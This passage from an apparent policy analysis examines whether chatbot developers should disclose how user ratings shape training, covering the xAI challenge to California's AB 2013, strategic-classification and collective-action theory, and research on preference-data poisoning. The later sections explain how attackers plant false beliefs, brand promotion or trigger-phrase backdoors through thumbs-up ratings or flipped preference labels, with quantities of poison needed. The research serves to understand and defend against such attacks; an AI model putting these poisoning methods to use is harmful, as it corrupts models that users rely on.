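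The ruling was preliminary, so xAI can still win the case. The company appealed on 17 March, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the original case during the appeal, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

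California and xAI still disagree about how specific the company has to be. In a July brief described by Popular AI, California argued that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that the law does not require datasets, algorithms or source code. Part of that defence would not apply to a law that required companies to publish weights or filtering rules.

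The Ninth Circuit might also decide the appeal without ruling on trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on compelled speech could undermine other disclosure laws. After such a ruling, companies could avoid publishing their weights even though no court had considered whether the weights have any value to a competitor.

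### What the companies published under the law

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all posted training data summaries, but these reveal little that a competitor could use. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long. It lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It also notes that users can opt out of having their content used for training. It does not mention ratings, and it covers all data cleaning in one sentence that refers to "a variety of techniques". OpenAI had already disclosed more voluntarily when it explained its failed ChatGPT update.

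Anthropic's summary is longer. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the summary lists four types of data, including "human preference data", and elsewhere mentions contributions from users who have opted in. This description doesn't specify whether the preference data comes from paid annotators, users' ratings or both. Anthropic states more directly on a help page for business customers that it may train on material they report through the thumbs buttons.

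xAI published its own limited summary the day after it sued. Popular AI describes it as a list of broad groups, including public internet data, third-party material and data from users. The law firm Goodwin, in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any specific dataset, and expects other developers to follow their example.

If California accepts summaries like these, xAI's takings claim becomes much weaker. Sokhansanj expects that xAI would then have to explain why it would lose trade secrets by publishing a similar summary when its competitors had lost none. But the public also learns little from summaries this vague. Johnston argues that Anthropic's summary falls short of the law's requirements, citing its figure for the size of the training data as an example. Anthropic put the size at "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained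 a model on 15 trillion in 2024.

On user feedback, the three summaries are roughly level 1 disclosures. They confirm that user data plays some part in training, which users could already have learned from the companies' privacy policies and help pages. They therefore provide almost no evidence about the commercial harm that publishing weights would cause.

### What a competitor would gain at each level

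In its motion, xAI described its competitive advantage in words, not in money. A rough way to think about the value of a published training detail is:

value to a rival = cost of the experiments it can skip × chance that the result works for the rival too

By this measure, level 1 is worth almost nothing, because any chatbot company can already guess that its competitors train on feedback. Level 2 might save a competitor some exploration. If a company reveals that hearts predict continued use better than thumbs-ups do, others may add a heart button, but they would still have to find out whether their own users treat hearts the same way.

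The commercial objection is more serious at level 3, because the weights are the result of experiments. In Han and colleagues' study, each version of Meta's assistant took between 6,000 and 12,000 chip-hours to train, which would cost about $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Meta can easily afford that. Live trials were probably the scarcer resource, because a company has a limited number of users to test on, and every trial exposes some of them to a version that may be worse.

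The cost of finding good values grows quickly when a reward has several weights. Trying four values for each of five weights gives 1,024 combinations. At $18,000 per training run, testing them all would cost more than $18 million, and larger models would cost more per run. A sensible company would test only some of the combinations, and if it knew a competitor's final choice, it could start its search near those values.

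Competitors can also save money by learning what failed. Lawyers call this kind of knowledge negative know-how, and it can qualify as a trade secret. For instance, a company that has read about Cursor's trouble with invalid tool requests can check its own reward for the same flaw before training. A list of failures may be more useful than a list of weights, because a competitor can avoid a mistake without copying the rest of the system.

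The main argument against valuing the weights highly is that their effect depends on things the company has not published. Suppose company A's reward model gives nearly all responses a user-feedback score between 0.4 and 0.6, while company B's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9. Both give user feedback a weight of 0.3. The gap between the top and bottom of each range then changes the reward by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 at company A, but by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 at company B.

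If B copied A's weight, user feedback would have four times as much influence at B as at A, all else being equal, and B's chatbot might become noticeably more flattering. To match A, B would need a weight of 0.075, which it could not calculate without knowing the spread of A's scores.

Some developers rescale their scores to a common range before combining them, which would mostly solve this problem. Other obstacles would remain. A's annotators may have preferred shorter answers than B's, or A may serve programmers while B serves teenagers. The two companies also start from models with different faults, so the weights that correct one model may make the other worse. A published weight is therefore useful to a competitor mainly as a starting point for its own experiments.

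Filtering rules (level 4) may be worth more to a competitor than weights, because many of them would work in any company's system. For example, a company might ignore ratings of a conversation's last message to avoid rewarding closing pleasantries, and a competitor could adopt that rule without knowing anything else about the company's reward. A new way of telling careful raters from careless ones would be even more valuable. Hattingh uses a similar case to explain where trade secret protection applies. A company can reveal that it filters its data without endangering the particular method that makes the filter good.

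At level 5, the competitor gets a copy of the finished reward model. It could use the model to score its own chatbot's responses and train on the scores, without hiring annotators or waiting for users to leave ratings. The reward model would also contain the company's judgments about what makes a good answer, in a form the competitor could use without understanding them. The trade secret claim would therefore be very strong. But a disclosure law would not need to go this far, because people who want to know whether flattery earns a chatbot a higher reward can learn much of that from levels 2 and 3, along with test results.

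### How rivals copy without any disclosure

Publication matters less if competitors can already get what they need in other ways, such as by hiring a company's former employees. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken with them. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

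Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had trouble proving its case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes the difficulty of showing that a competitor actually used a stolen secret in its AI system. Companies therefore have reason to guard their training methods closely, since they cannot count on a court to repair the damage after a leak. Secrecy also protects them less than it seems to, because a leaked method could spread without anyone being able to prove it.

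A competitor can also copy a chatbot's behaviour through distillation, which means sending the chatbot many prompts and training another model to produce similar answers. The competitor does not need to know any weights, because the answers already reflect them. If the original developer's reward favoured a warm tone and short paragraphs, the copy will tend to have both.

American developers have accused Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, for example, has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

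If distillation has helped competitors catch up, they did so even though American companies kept their reward weights secret. That would weaken the commercial objection to publishing the weights, because publication would add little to what competitors can already copy. But distillation only transfers a chatbot's behaviour, including its faults, and the original developer can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts. Disclosure would reveal how the developer produced that behaviour, which is more useful to a company that wants to improve on the original than to one that wants to imitate it. A competitor could also distil a chatbot first and then use its developer's reward weights as a starting point for further training.

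Neither xAI's motion nor the accusations of distillation includes an estimate of what a published reward recipe would be worth to a competitor. A company could estimate this roughly by having two teams train the same model for a new group of users, giving only one team a competitor's published weights, and comparing how many training runs and live trials each team needed to reach the same quality.

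## What theory says about hiding a scoring rule

The other two objections to disclosure, rating campaigns and poisoning, concern people who would change their behaviour if they knew how a developer used feedback. Theorists have mostly studied this problem in lending and hiring, where a bank or an employer decides whether to tell applicants how it scores them. In their models, a firm can make more mistakes if it hides a well-designed rule than if it publishes it.

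### People who adapt to a rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who take out extra credit cards because they think the bank will see this as a good sign, even though the cards do not make them more likely to repay.

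In the standard model, the firm chooses a rule, and each applicant then finds the cheapest change that would get her approved. Approval is worth 1 to her and rejection −1, so she makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The firm can foresee this and set a stricter rule.

Most of this research assumes that applicants know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues studied applicants who have to guess it, for instance from their friends' results. People do try to work out secret rules, as in Germany, where a campaign collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the formula used by SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

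### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the true rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. The first term is the share of applicants the firm misjudges when it applies f but they have prepared for f̂. The second is the share it misjudges when they know f. If the first term is larger, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

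Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applicants at 0.5 or above deserve to pass. Anyone can raise their measured score by up to 0.2 without becoming more deserving.

| Bar | What applicants do | Whom the firm misjudges | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, published | Aim for 0.7 | Nobody | 0% |
| 0.7, hidden | Guess 0.65 | Deserving people from 0.5 to 0.7, who fail | 20% |
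| 0.7, hidden | Guess 0.75 | Deserving people from 0.5 to 0.55, who fail | 5% |
| 0.5, hidden | Make no attempt to raise their scores | Nobody | 0% |
| 0.5, published | Aim for 0.5 | Undeserving people from 0.3 to 0.5, who pass | 20% |

A firm that sets its threshold at 0.7 is allowing for gaming, which can raise a score by up to 0.2. When the firm publishes the threshold, everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 can reach it, but someone at 0.49 can reach only 0.69.

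If the firm hides its bar of 0.7 and applicants guess 0.65, those who start lower raise their scores to 0.65 and stop, because they see no reason to go further. Those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they have already passed. The guess misclassifies only 5% of the scores, but it causes a 20% error because so many applicants stop just short of the real bar. A guess of 0.69 would cause the same error. An overestimate does less harm in this example, since only people who think the bar is out of reach give up.

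A firm that sets its bar at 0.5 has no such defence. It makes no errors if nobody games the rule, but once it publishes the bar, everyone who scores 0.3 or more can pass. Secrecy therefore lowers its error rate by 20 percentage points, which means its price of opacity is minus 20 points.

In both cases, hiding the rule causes some applicants to fail who would otherwise have passed. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding the rule never helps an applicant pass, because applicants who know the rule will meet it whenever passing is worth the effort. Secrecy therefore helps a firm if undeserving applicants would pass its published rule, but it can hurt a firm that has raised its standard and relies on deserving applicants to meet it.

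They also prove that hiding the rule must increase total error if it changes the result for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudges. Suppose the published rule misjudges 3% of people and hiding it changes the result for 10%. Hiding it can correct the result for at most 3% of people, so at least 7% are newly misjudged, and total error rises by at least 4 percentage points.

The researchers then simulated gaming with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website, using a rule designed to withstand gaming by applicants who knew it. Hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few other people's results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, roughly half of the deserving ones who would have passed under the published rule failed under the hidden one. People with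 few contacts on the site were at a particular disadvantage because they had fewer results to learn from.

The firm's difficulty is that it doesn't know what applicants will guess. If the firm in the example knew that everyone would guess 0.65, it could lower its hidden bar to 0.65 and cut its error from 20% to 5%. Even then, it would do better by publishing a bar of 0.7.

In chatbot training, a cap like Meta's limit on each character's share of the sample resembles the raised bar. A reward based on heart reactions is more like the undefended bar if it is reliable only while users don't realise those reactions count. The developers with the weakest defences therefore have the best case for secrecy, at least until someone works out the rule.

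### Why two models disagree about transparency

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) reaches a less favourable conclusion about publishing a scoring rule. In one example, a school could predict pupils' success from the number of books in their homes. If parents knew that the school used this number for admissions, they would buy books.

Their "price of transparency" is the designer's error when users know the algorithm and distort their data, divided by the error when users report truthfully. Suppose the distortion is unrelated to the quality the designer wants to measure and varies as much as that quality does. If the designer sorts people into two groups, the formulas give a ratio of about 1.5, so publishing the algorithm raises the average squared error by about half.

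The price of transparency can't fall below 1 in this model because Akyol and colleagues assume that users are truthful whenever the algorithm is secret, and that nothing users do in response to publication helps the designer.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) drops the second assumption. In its model, an employer wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent directly. The employer looks at education, which is easier for talented people to acquire and makes them more productive. It also looks at a trait that happens to be more common among talented people, such as wearing glasses.

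Suppose 100 people, half of them talented, apply for jobs that pay 10 (all the numbers are invented). A talented employee produces 15 and an untalented one produces nothing, but education raises either one's output by 3. Education costs a talented person 5 and an untalented person 12. Eighty percent of the talented applicants wear glasses, as do 20% of the others.

If the employer keeps its rule secret, it can hire the 50 people with glasses, 40 of whom are talented, and make a profit of 100. Talented applicants have little reason to get an education. Without one, they have an 80% chance of a job that pays 10, which is worth 8 to them. With one, they would be sure of the job but would keep only 5 after paying for it.

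Once the employer publishes its rule, everyone wears glasses, and the employer can no longer learn anything from them. Talented applicants now have to get an education to stand out. The others don't get one because it would cost them more than the job pays. The employer hires the 50 educated applicants, and its profit rises to 400. Even if education added nothing to output, the profit would be 250, because the cost of education keeps untalented applicants from copying the talented ones.

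The talented applicants are worse off, since they now get 5 instead of an expected 8. Wang and colleagues find that the employer and the applicants usually want opposite policies, though both can gain in some cases. The employer may gain more from publication when the hidden trait predicts talent well, because talented people then have the least reason to invest in education.

The two models differ in how they assume people respond to secret and public rules. Akyol and colleagues assume that people provide honest data when the rule is secret, and that publishing it only distorts the data. Wang and colleagues assume that secrecy makes talented people complacent, and that publishing the rule can push them towards something useful to the employer or hard for others to imitate.

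A chatbot developer would benefit in the way Wang and colleagues describe only if honest raters could do something more easily than campaigners. Written explanations would do little to distinguish the two groups, because a campaigner can have a chatbot write thousands of them. Months of ordinary use would work better, since honest users build up that history anyway. A developer could announce that it gives more weight to established accounts without helping someone who has just created a thousand new ones. This would not stop a campaign by long-standing users, such as admirers of a retired model.

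### How large a group needs to be

The models above treat applicants as individuals. One rating among millions has almost no effect, so a rating campaign needs many people. In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate how they use their own data to steer a system that learns from it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how a group's success depends on its share of the data.

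In their main example, members add a distinctive signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attach the label they want the system to learn. Success, S, is the chance that the trained system gives that label to new items with the signal. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the bound for systems that learn imperfectly. For one that fits its training data as well as possible, it reduces to:

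S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data favours a different label, from 0 for no conflict to 1 for complete conflict. The group does well when its examples far outnumber the ordinary ones that contain the signal.

In the worst case, where Δ equals 1, a group with 0.1% of the data is guaranteed about 90% success if the signal appears in one ordinary item in 10,000. If the signal appears in one item in 100, the group needs about 9% of the data for the same guarantee. This suggests that a campaign could more easily change how a system treats a rare phrase than a common political topic. The bound gives only a minimum success rate, so smaller groups may also succeed.

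Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model that assigned skills to freelancers' résumés. When group members could change both the text and the labels, they controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label (1% to 5% of the whole dataset), and even then they could not reliably make their label the model's first choice.

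### What the group has to know

A group needs to know very little about a system to plant a rare signal in it. Making the system ignore some feature of the data takes more information, namely statistics about the whole population, which members can estimate by pooling their own data. The most powerful strategy that Hardt and colleagues analyse can, under certain conditions, steer a model towards almost any version the group chooses. But the group has to see the model at every update and calculate how the next batch of data would change it, so a list of reward weights would not be enough.

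Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that a group would not normally know the quantities in the bound. They show how members can estimate their chances in advance from their pooled data and the total number of people in the training set, given an assumption about how closely the system fits that data. Estimates improve with the number of members, so 1% of users can plan better on a large platform than on a small one. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that success also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. A group that doesn't know the algorithm may therefore misjudge how many members it needs.

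The bound also suggests how much a filtering rule could affect a rating campaign. Suppose a group supplies 1% of all ratings, and its signal appears in one ordinary item in 1,000. In the worst case, the bound guarantees about 90% success. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the group's ratings and nobody else's, the guarantee drops to about 1%. A group that knew the rule might get its ratings past the filter and recover most of that loss.

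Disclosure could also affect whether people join a group that coordinates its ratings. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining takes effort, and outsiders enjoy part of the benefit anyway. If the effort equals a fifth of the benefit of success and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group's chance of success exceeds 40%. If people think there is only a 50% chance that the developer uses ratings, that threshold rises to 80%. Confirming that ratings count would therefore help recruiters wherever users don't already know it. Publishing a very low weight could discourage volunteers by showing that their ratings would achieve little.

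### Several groups at once

A popular chatbot might attract several campaigns, which could interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In some cases, groups' success rates fell from nearly 100% when they acted alone to about 25% when both acted. The paper also simulated groups that could only give films the highest or lowest rating and had no access to the recommendation system. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

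In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for competition to the theoretical bound. The penalty grows when other groups use the same signal but want a different label.

A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), considers groups of equal size. Groups that attach the same label to the same signal are as effective as one large group. If groups use unrelated signals, each group's effectiveness depends only on its own size. Groups that attach different labels to the same signal can cancel each other out. The team calculated guarantees for four groups that together controlled 40% of the data. When the groups were similar in size, the average guarantee was 97% if they wanted the same label and close to zero if they all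 wanted different ones.

Mistakes by a group's own members can reduce its success, much as competition from outside does. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues had some members use the wrong character or put it in the wrong place, and in the worst cases success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with twice as much data and a 40% error rate.

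Publishing a scoring rule could help a campaign to manipulate feedback, because its organisers could give participants exact instructions. Their opponents would get the same information, which might protect the system in a political dispute where both sides are organised. It would offer little protection against a campaign by admirers of a retired model, because few people would organise to oppose them.

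### Where ratings differ from loan applications

These models fit chatbot ratings poorly in some respects. In a collective action model, members choose both the content and its label, whereas a chatbot user chooses the prompt and the rating but the chatbot writes the response. The bound also describes a system that sorts items into categories. It might apply roughly to a reward model, but the chatbot's behaviour also depends on the other parts of its reward.

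A bigger problem with applying the theory of strategic classification to chatbot feedback is that raters are not being judged themselves. A deserving loan applicant has as much reason to learn the bank's rule as an undeserving one, which is why a firm with a good defence against gaming can gain from publishing its rule. An honest chatbot user gains almost nothing if their thumbs-up counts, so they are unlikely to study the rules, while a campaigner who wants to influence the chatbot has a strong reason to do so.

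Suppose a developer counts only ratings that come with a comment. It has 1,000 honest raters and 100 campaigners, and 5% of each group write comments when they don't know the rule. The developer then counts 50 honest ratings and 5 from campaigners, so campaigners supply 9% of the counted ratings. If it publishes the rule and only the campaigners respond, all 100 of them write comments and their share rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but publishing a rule would raise the campaigners' share whenever they can easily satisfy it and honest users don't respond to it.

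A hidden filter is also harder to work out than a hidden loan rule, because raters never find out whether their ratings counted, while loan applicants learn the bank's decision and can tell others. Secrecy therefore probably adds less error to rating filters than to loan decisions, so the case for keeping the filters secret is stronger.

The models also leave out saboteurs. An applicant in strategic classification won't spend more on gaming than approval is worth to her, and Hardt and colleagues describe their groups as people legitimately pursuing their own interests. Someone who wants to damage a chatbot may have a much larger budget and does not care if honest users get worse answers. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues mention groups that want a system to perform badly overall, but don't include them in their experiments. Knowing the exact weights would help such a group less, because it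 doesn't need to produce any particular behaviour, but it would still have to get its ratings past the filters.

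## How much bad feedback it takes to change a model

An attacker who wants to poison a chatbot through its feedback buttons can only ask questions, wait for the chatbot to give an answer that suits the attack and approve it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, describes this gaming of thumbs-up ratings as a way to shift a model gradually without breaking into the developer's systems. Since 2024, researchers have tested several kinds of preference poisoning on models they trained themselves. A few hundred bad examples were enough in some experiments, while thousands failed in others. The result depended mostly on what the attacker controlled and how the researchers trained the model.

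### An attacker with only prompts and thumbs

The experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real user's position. The attacker chooses the prompts and ratings, but the model writes every response. The attacker therefore has to get the model to make a false claim sometimes, and then approve the claim whenever it appears.

The team simulated this attack rather than trying it on a real product. They assembled 2,000 rated responses, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on all of them. Their training method, KTO, makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model.

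One of the false claims concerned an invented animal called a wag. After training the model, the researchers asked it to choose between a statement that described the wag as a real African animal and one that denied it existed. The model chose the false statement in 51% of questions in one variant of the attack and 65% in the other, where the attacker's prompts were closer to the test question. When the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, the model chose it in 97% of questions. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

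The July 2025 version of the paper gives the rate before the attack as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, and a revised version gives 5%. The increase is large either way. But a model that picked at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time, so a result of 51% means the model had stopped favouring the true one. Only the 65% result shows a preference for the false claim about wags.

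The team also planted fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. According to the July version, the model chose the fake news on 85% of questions after training on 1,000 poisoned ratings and 2,000 honest ones. Raising the number of honest ratings to 10,000 cut the attacker's share of the data from 33% to 9%, but the model still chose the fake news on 73% of questions. The original model already chose it 34% of the time, so the attack added 51 percentage points in the first case and 39 in the second.

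The revised version describes the 73% result as a ratio of 1 to 100. That would mean about 100 poisoned ratings instead of 1,000, so the number needed for the attack is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Choosing a false answer and writing one

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. The revised paper also reports what happened when the researchers asked open questions, such as what a wag is. These are the results with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000:

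| What the attacker planted | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Model chose it in 51% or 65% | Model kept to its original answers |
| Fake financial news | Model chose it in 80.7% | Model kept to its original answers |
| An insecure coding habit | Model chose it in 53% | Model used it in 60% |

Adding more poisoned examples strengthened the attack only gradually. With 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers to open questions about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. To reach that rate, an attacker would have needed to submit 5,000 ratings, as many as all the honest users combined.

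The coding attack, which taught the model to switch off a security check when a program connects to a website, worked much better. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to replace its knowledge with a new claim. If so, a rating campaign could more easily make a chatbot flattering or careless than make it assert a particular falsehood.

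The abstract of the 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* presents the weakness as general because the effects also appeared under a second training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses, again without a separate reward model. The revised paper calls the results "comparable to KTO", but its figures for DPO are much lower, at about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. These results confirm that the attack can have some effect under DPO, but they also suggest that the July results depended heavily on the choice of KTO.

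*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between how a model ranks responses and what it writes. In one experiment, 10% of the preference pairs were bad. Before training, the two models ranked the attacker's response higher in 6.5% and 1.3% of those pairs. After training with DPO, they ranked it higher in 98.7% and 99.6%, but the attack had limited success in the text they produced.

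The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO teaches a model to rank one response above another, which does not necessarily make the higher-ranked response likely. Suppose a model would write the attacker's response once in a million attempts and the honest alternative once in ten million (invented figures). The attacker's response is ten times as likely, but users will almost never see either. Tests in which a model chooses between answers can therefore overstate how much a poisoning attack would affect users.

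### Attackers who write the answers

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more power. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker could insert complete preference pairs into a developer's dataset. The attacker wrote the preferred response and chose the rejected one, aiming to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, positively or negatively.

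The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (an addition of about 1%), and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 comparisons between chatbot responses (about 5%). Reward models trained on the mixtures preferred the attacker's responses to the original winners about 80% to 95% of the time. They were as accurate as before on ordinary comparisons, so a standard accuracy check would not have exposed the attack.

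The team then used these reward models to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked responses after three rounds of training. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Positive mentions were much easier to plant than negative ones. On the smaller dataset, every attack that promoted a company or group made the model mention it favourably in response to at least 95% of test prompts.

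In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of attack on 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They altered 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred response mentioned a name, such as Tesla or Trump, whenever the prompt ended with a certain phrase, called a trigger. Behaviour planted this way is called a backdoor. Averaged over four names, the attack raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable.

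Results varied almost as much within a single model. The same attack on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters raised mentions of Trump by 96 points but mentions of Tesla by only 4, so a developer could not learn much about its exposure from testing one name.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of the rate of mentions rose in a straight line with that share. For Tesla in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, their fitted line is:

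ln(f) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

Here f is the share of responses that mention Tesla, and r is the poisoned share of the data. The formula gives about 0.25% of responses at a poisoned share of 1%, about 4.5% at 3% and about 79% at 5%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. Fu and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially. For this name and model, however, the formula suggests that a small attack has almost no effect and a moderately larger one has a large effect. A filter that removed half the poison from a 5% attack would therefore prevent most of the mentions.

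A chatbot user has much weaker access than the attackers in these two papers. The chatbot writes the responses, so the user can't supply a polished advertisement for Tesla and mark it as the winner. The user's feedback can only strengthen behaviour that the chatbot already sometimes shows. Baumgärtner and colleagues let their attacker also poison the examples that the language model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. From the pattern of successes and failures, they concluded that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target favourably (or unfavourably, for a negative attack) in more than about 5% of its responses.

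Whole-pair attacks are still realistic for someone who can contribute to a public dataset that developers use, or who works for a company that supplies comparisons. Learning which datasets a developer uses would help such a person more than learning how much weight the developer gives to user feedback. Baumgärtner and colleagues assumed that their attacker had no control over how the developer used the data.

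### Direct training and separate reward models

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker whose access falls between these two. The attacker tries to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase by adding the phrase to some prompts in the preference data and reversing which of the two existing responses is marked as better. A chatbot user asked to pick the better of two answers could do something similar if one of the answers was bad enough to be worth promoting.

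The results depended heavily on the training method. When the researchers trained a small model directly on the preference pairs with DPO, reversing 1.5% of the verdicts made it comply with 92.8% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, and reversing 2% raised this to 100%. When they trained a separate reward model and then used its scores for reinforcement learning, reversing even 5% of the verdicts had almost no effect.

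The attack on the reward model succeeded only when the researchers also poisoned some of the examples that the language model imitated in the first stage of post-training. Poisoning those examples alone also had almost no effect on the finished model, because the later training suppressed the bad behaviour. When they poisoned both stages, the larger models complied with many of the harmful requests, but the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, still resisted. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a developer who tests each stage separately could conclude that both are safe.

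This helps explain why the attacks in *Best-of-Venom*, which also poisoned both stages, succeeded. It also fits an earlier experiment by Rando and Tramèr, in which a backdoor meant to work on any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. These results suggest that a developer with a separate reward model has some protection against an attacker who can influence only the ratings. The protection may be weaker for easier goals, since a chatbot does not have to overcome its safety training to praise a brand.

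The protection would also shrink if a developer used ratings to choose examples for imitation, because the same ratings could affect both stages. Nie and colleagues did something similar at Meta, using predicted thumbs-up ratings to help rank candidate training responses. Sanderson and colleagues point out that training on mathematics or code with checkable answers uses no human preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

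### Whether honest ratings dilute the poison

A popular chatbot receives far more honest ratings than one attacker could submit. If a developer trained on 500,000 ratings, roughly the number in Anthropic's analysis, and an attack required 10% of them, the attacker would have to supply about 50,000. If the attack required a fixed number, such as 200, the attacker would have to supply only 0.04% of the ratings.

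*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published despite the risk, is the best-known evidence that the number of bad samples needed stays about the same as the training data grows. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest models had trained on far more clean text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned later fine-tuning, but they studied text that models learn to imitate, not ratings.

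Theory about preference data points the other way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite an analysis by Nika and colleagues which found that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai studied attackers who reverse existing verdicts instead. In a simplified version of DPO, they proved that an attacker who wants to produce a particular model must reverse at least this many:

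number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

The term ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a training setting that determines how much each reversal counts. The pull adds up over all the honest comparisons, so doubling the amount of similar honest data would roughly double the minimum number of reversals the attacker needs.

Both results can be right because the attackers have different goals. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a rare phrase appears, and ordinary data contains almost nothing about that phrase, so adding more ordinary data does little to counter the attack. The attacker in the theoretical result wants to change the model as a whole, and every honest comparison counteracts that change. The theory of collective action reaches a similar conclusion about rare phrases and common topics.

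By this reasoning, *LLM Hypnosis* may underestimate how well honest users would protect a live chatbot. Its honest ratings came from a general-purpose dataset, and probably very few concerned the S&P 500. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the extra ratings did little because they were largely unrelated to the attack. Real users ask about the stock market every day, and many would reject an answer that invented a crash, though few would correct a false claim about an obscure company.

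Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German words, but every prompt included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

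In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, so the model could not tell which of them went with German. The clean lists showed that the task did not, which left the name. Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple formula for L, the share of the planted trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

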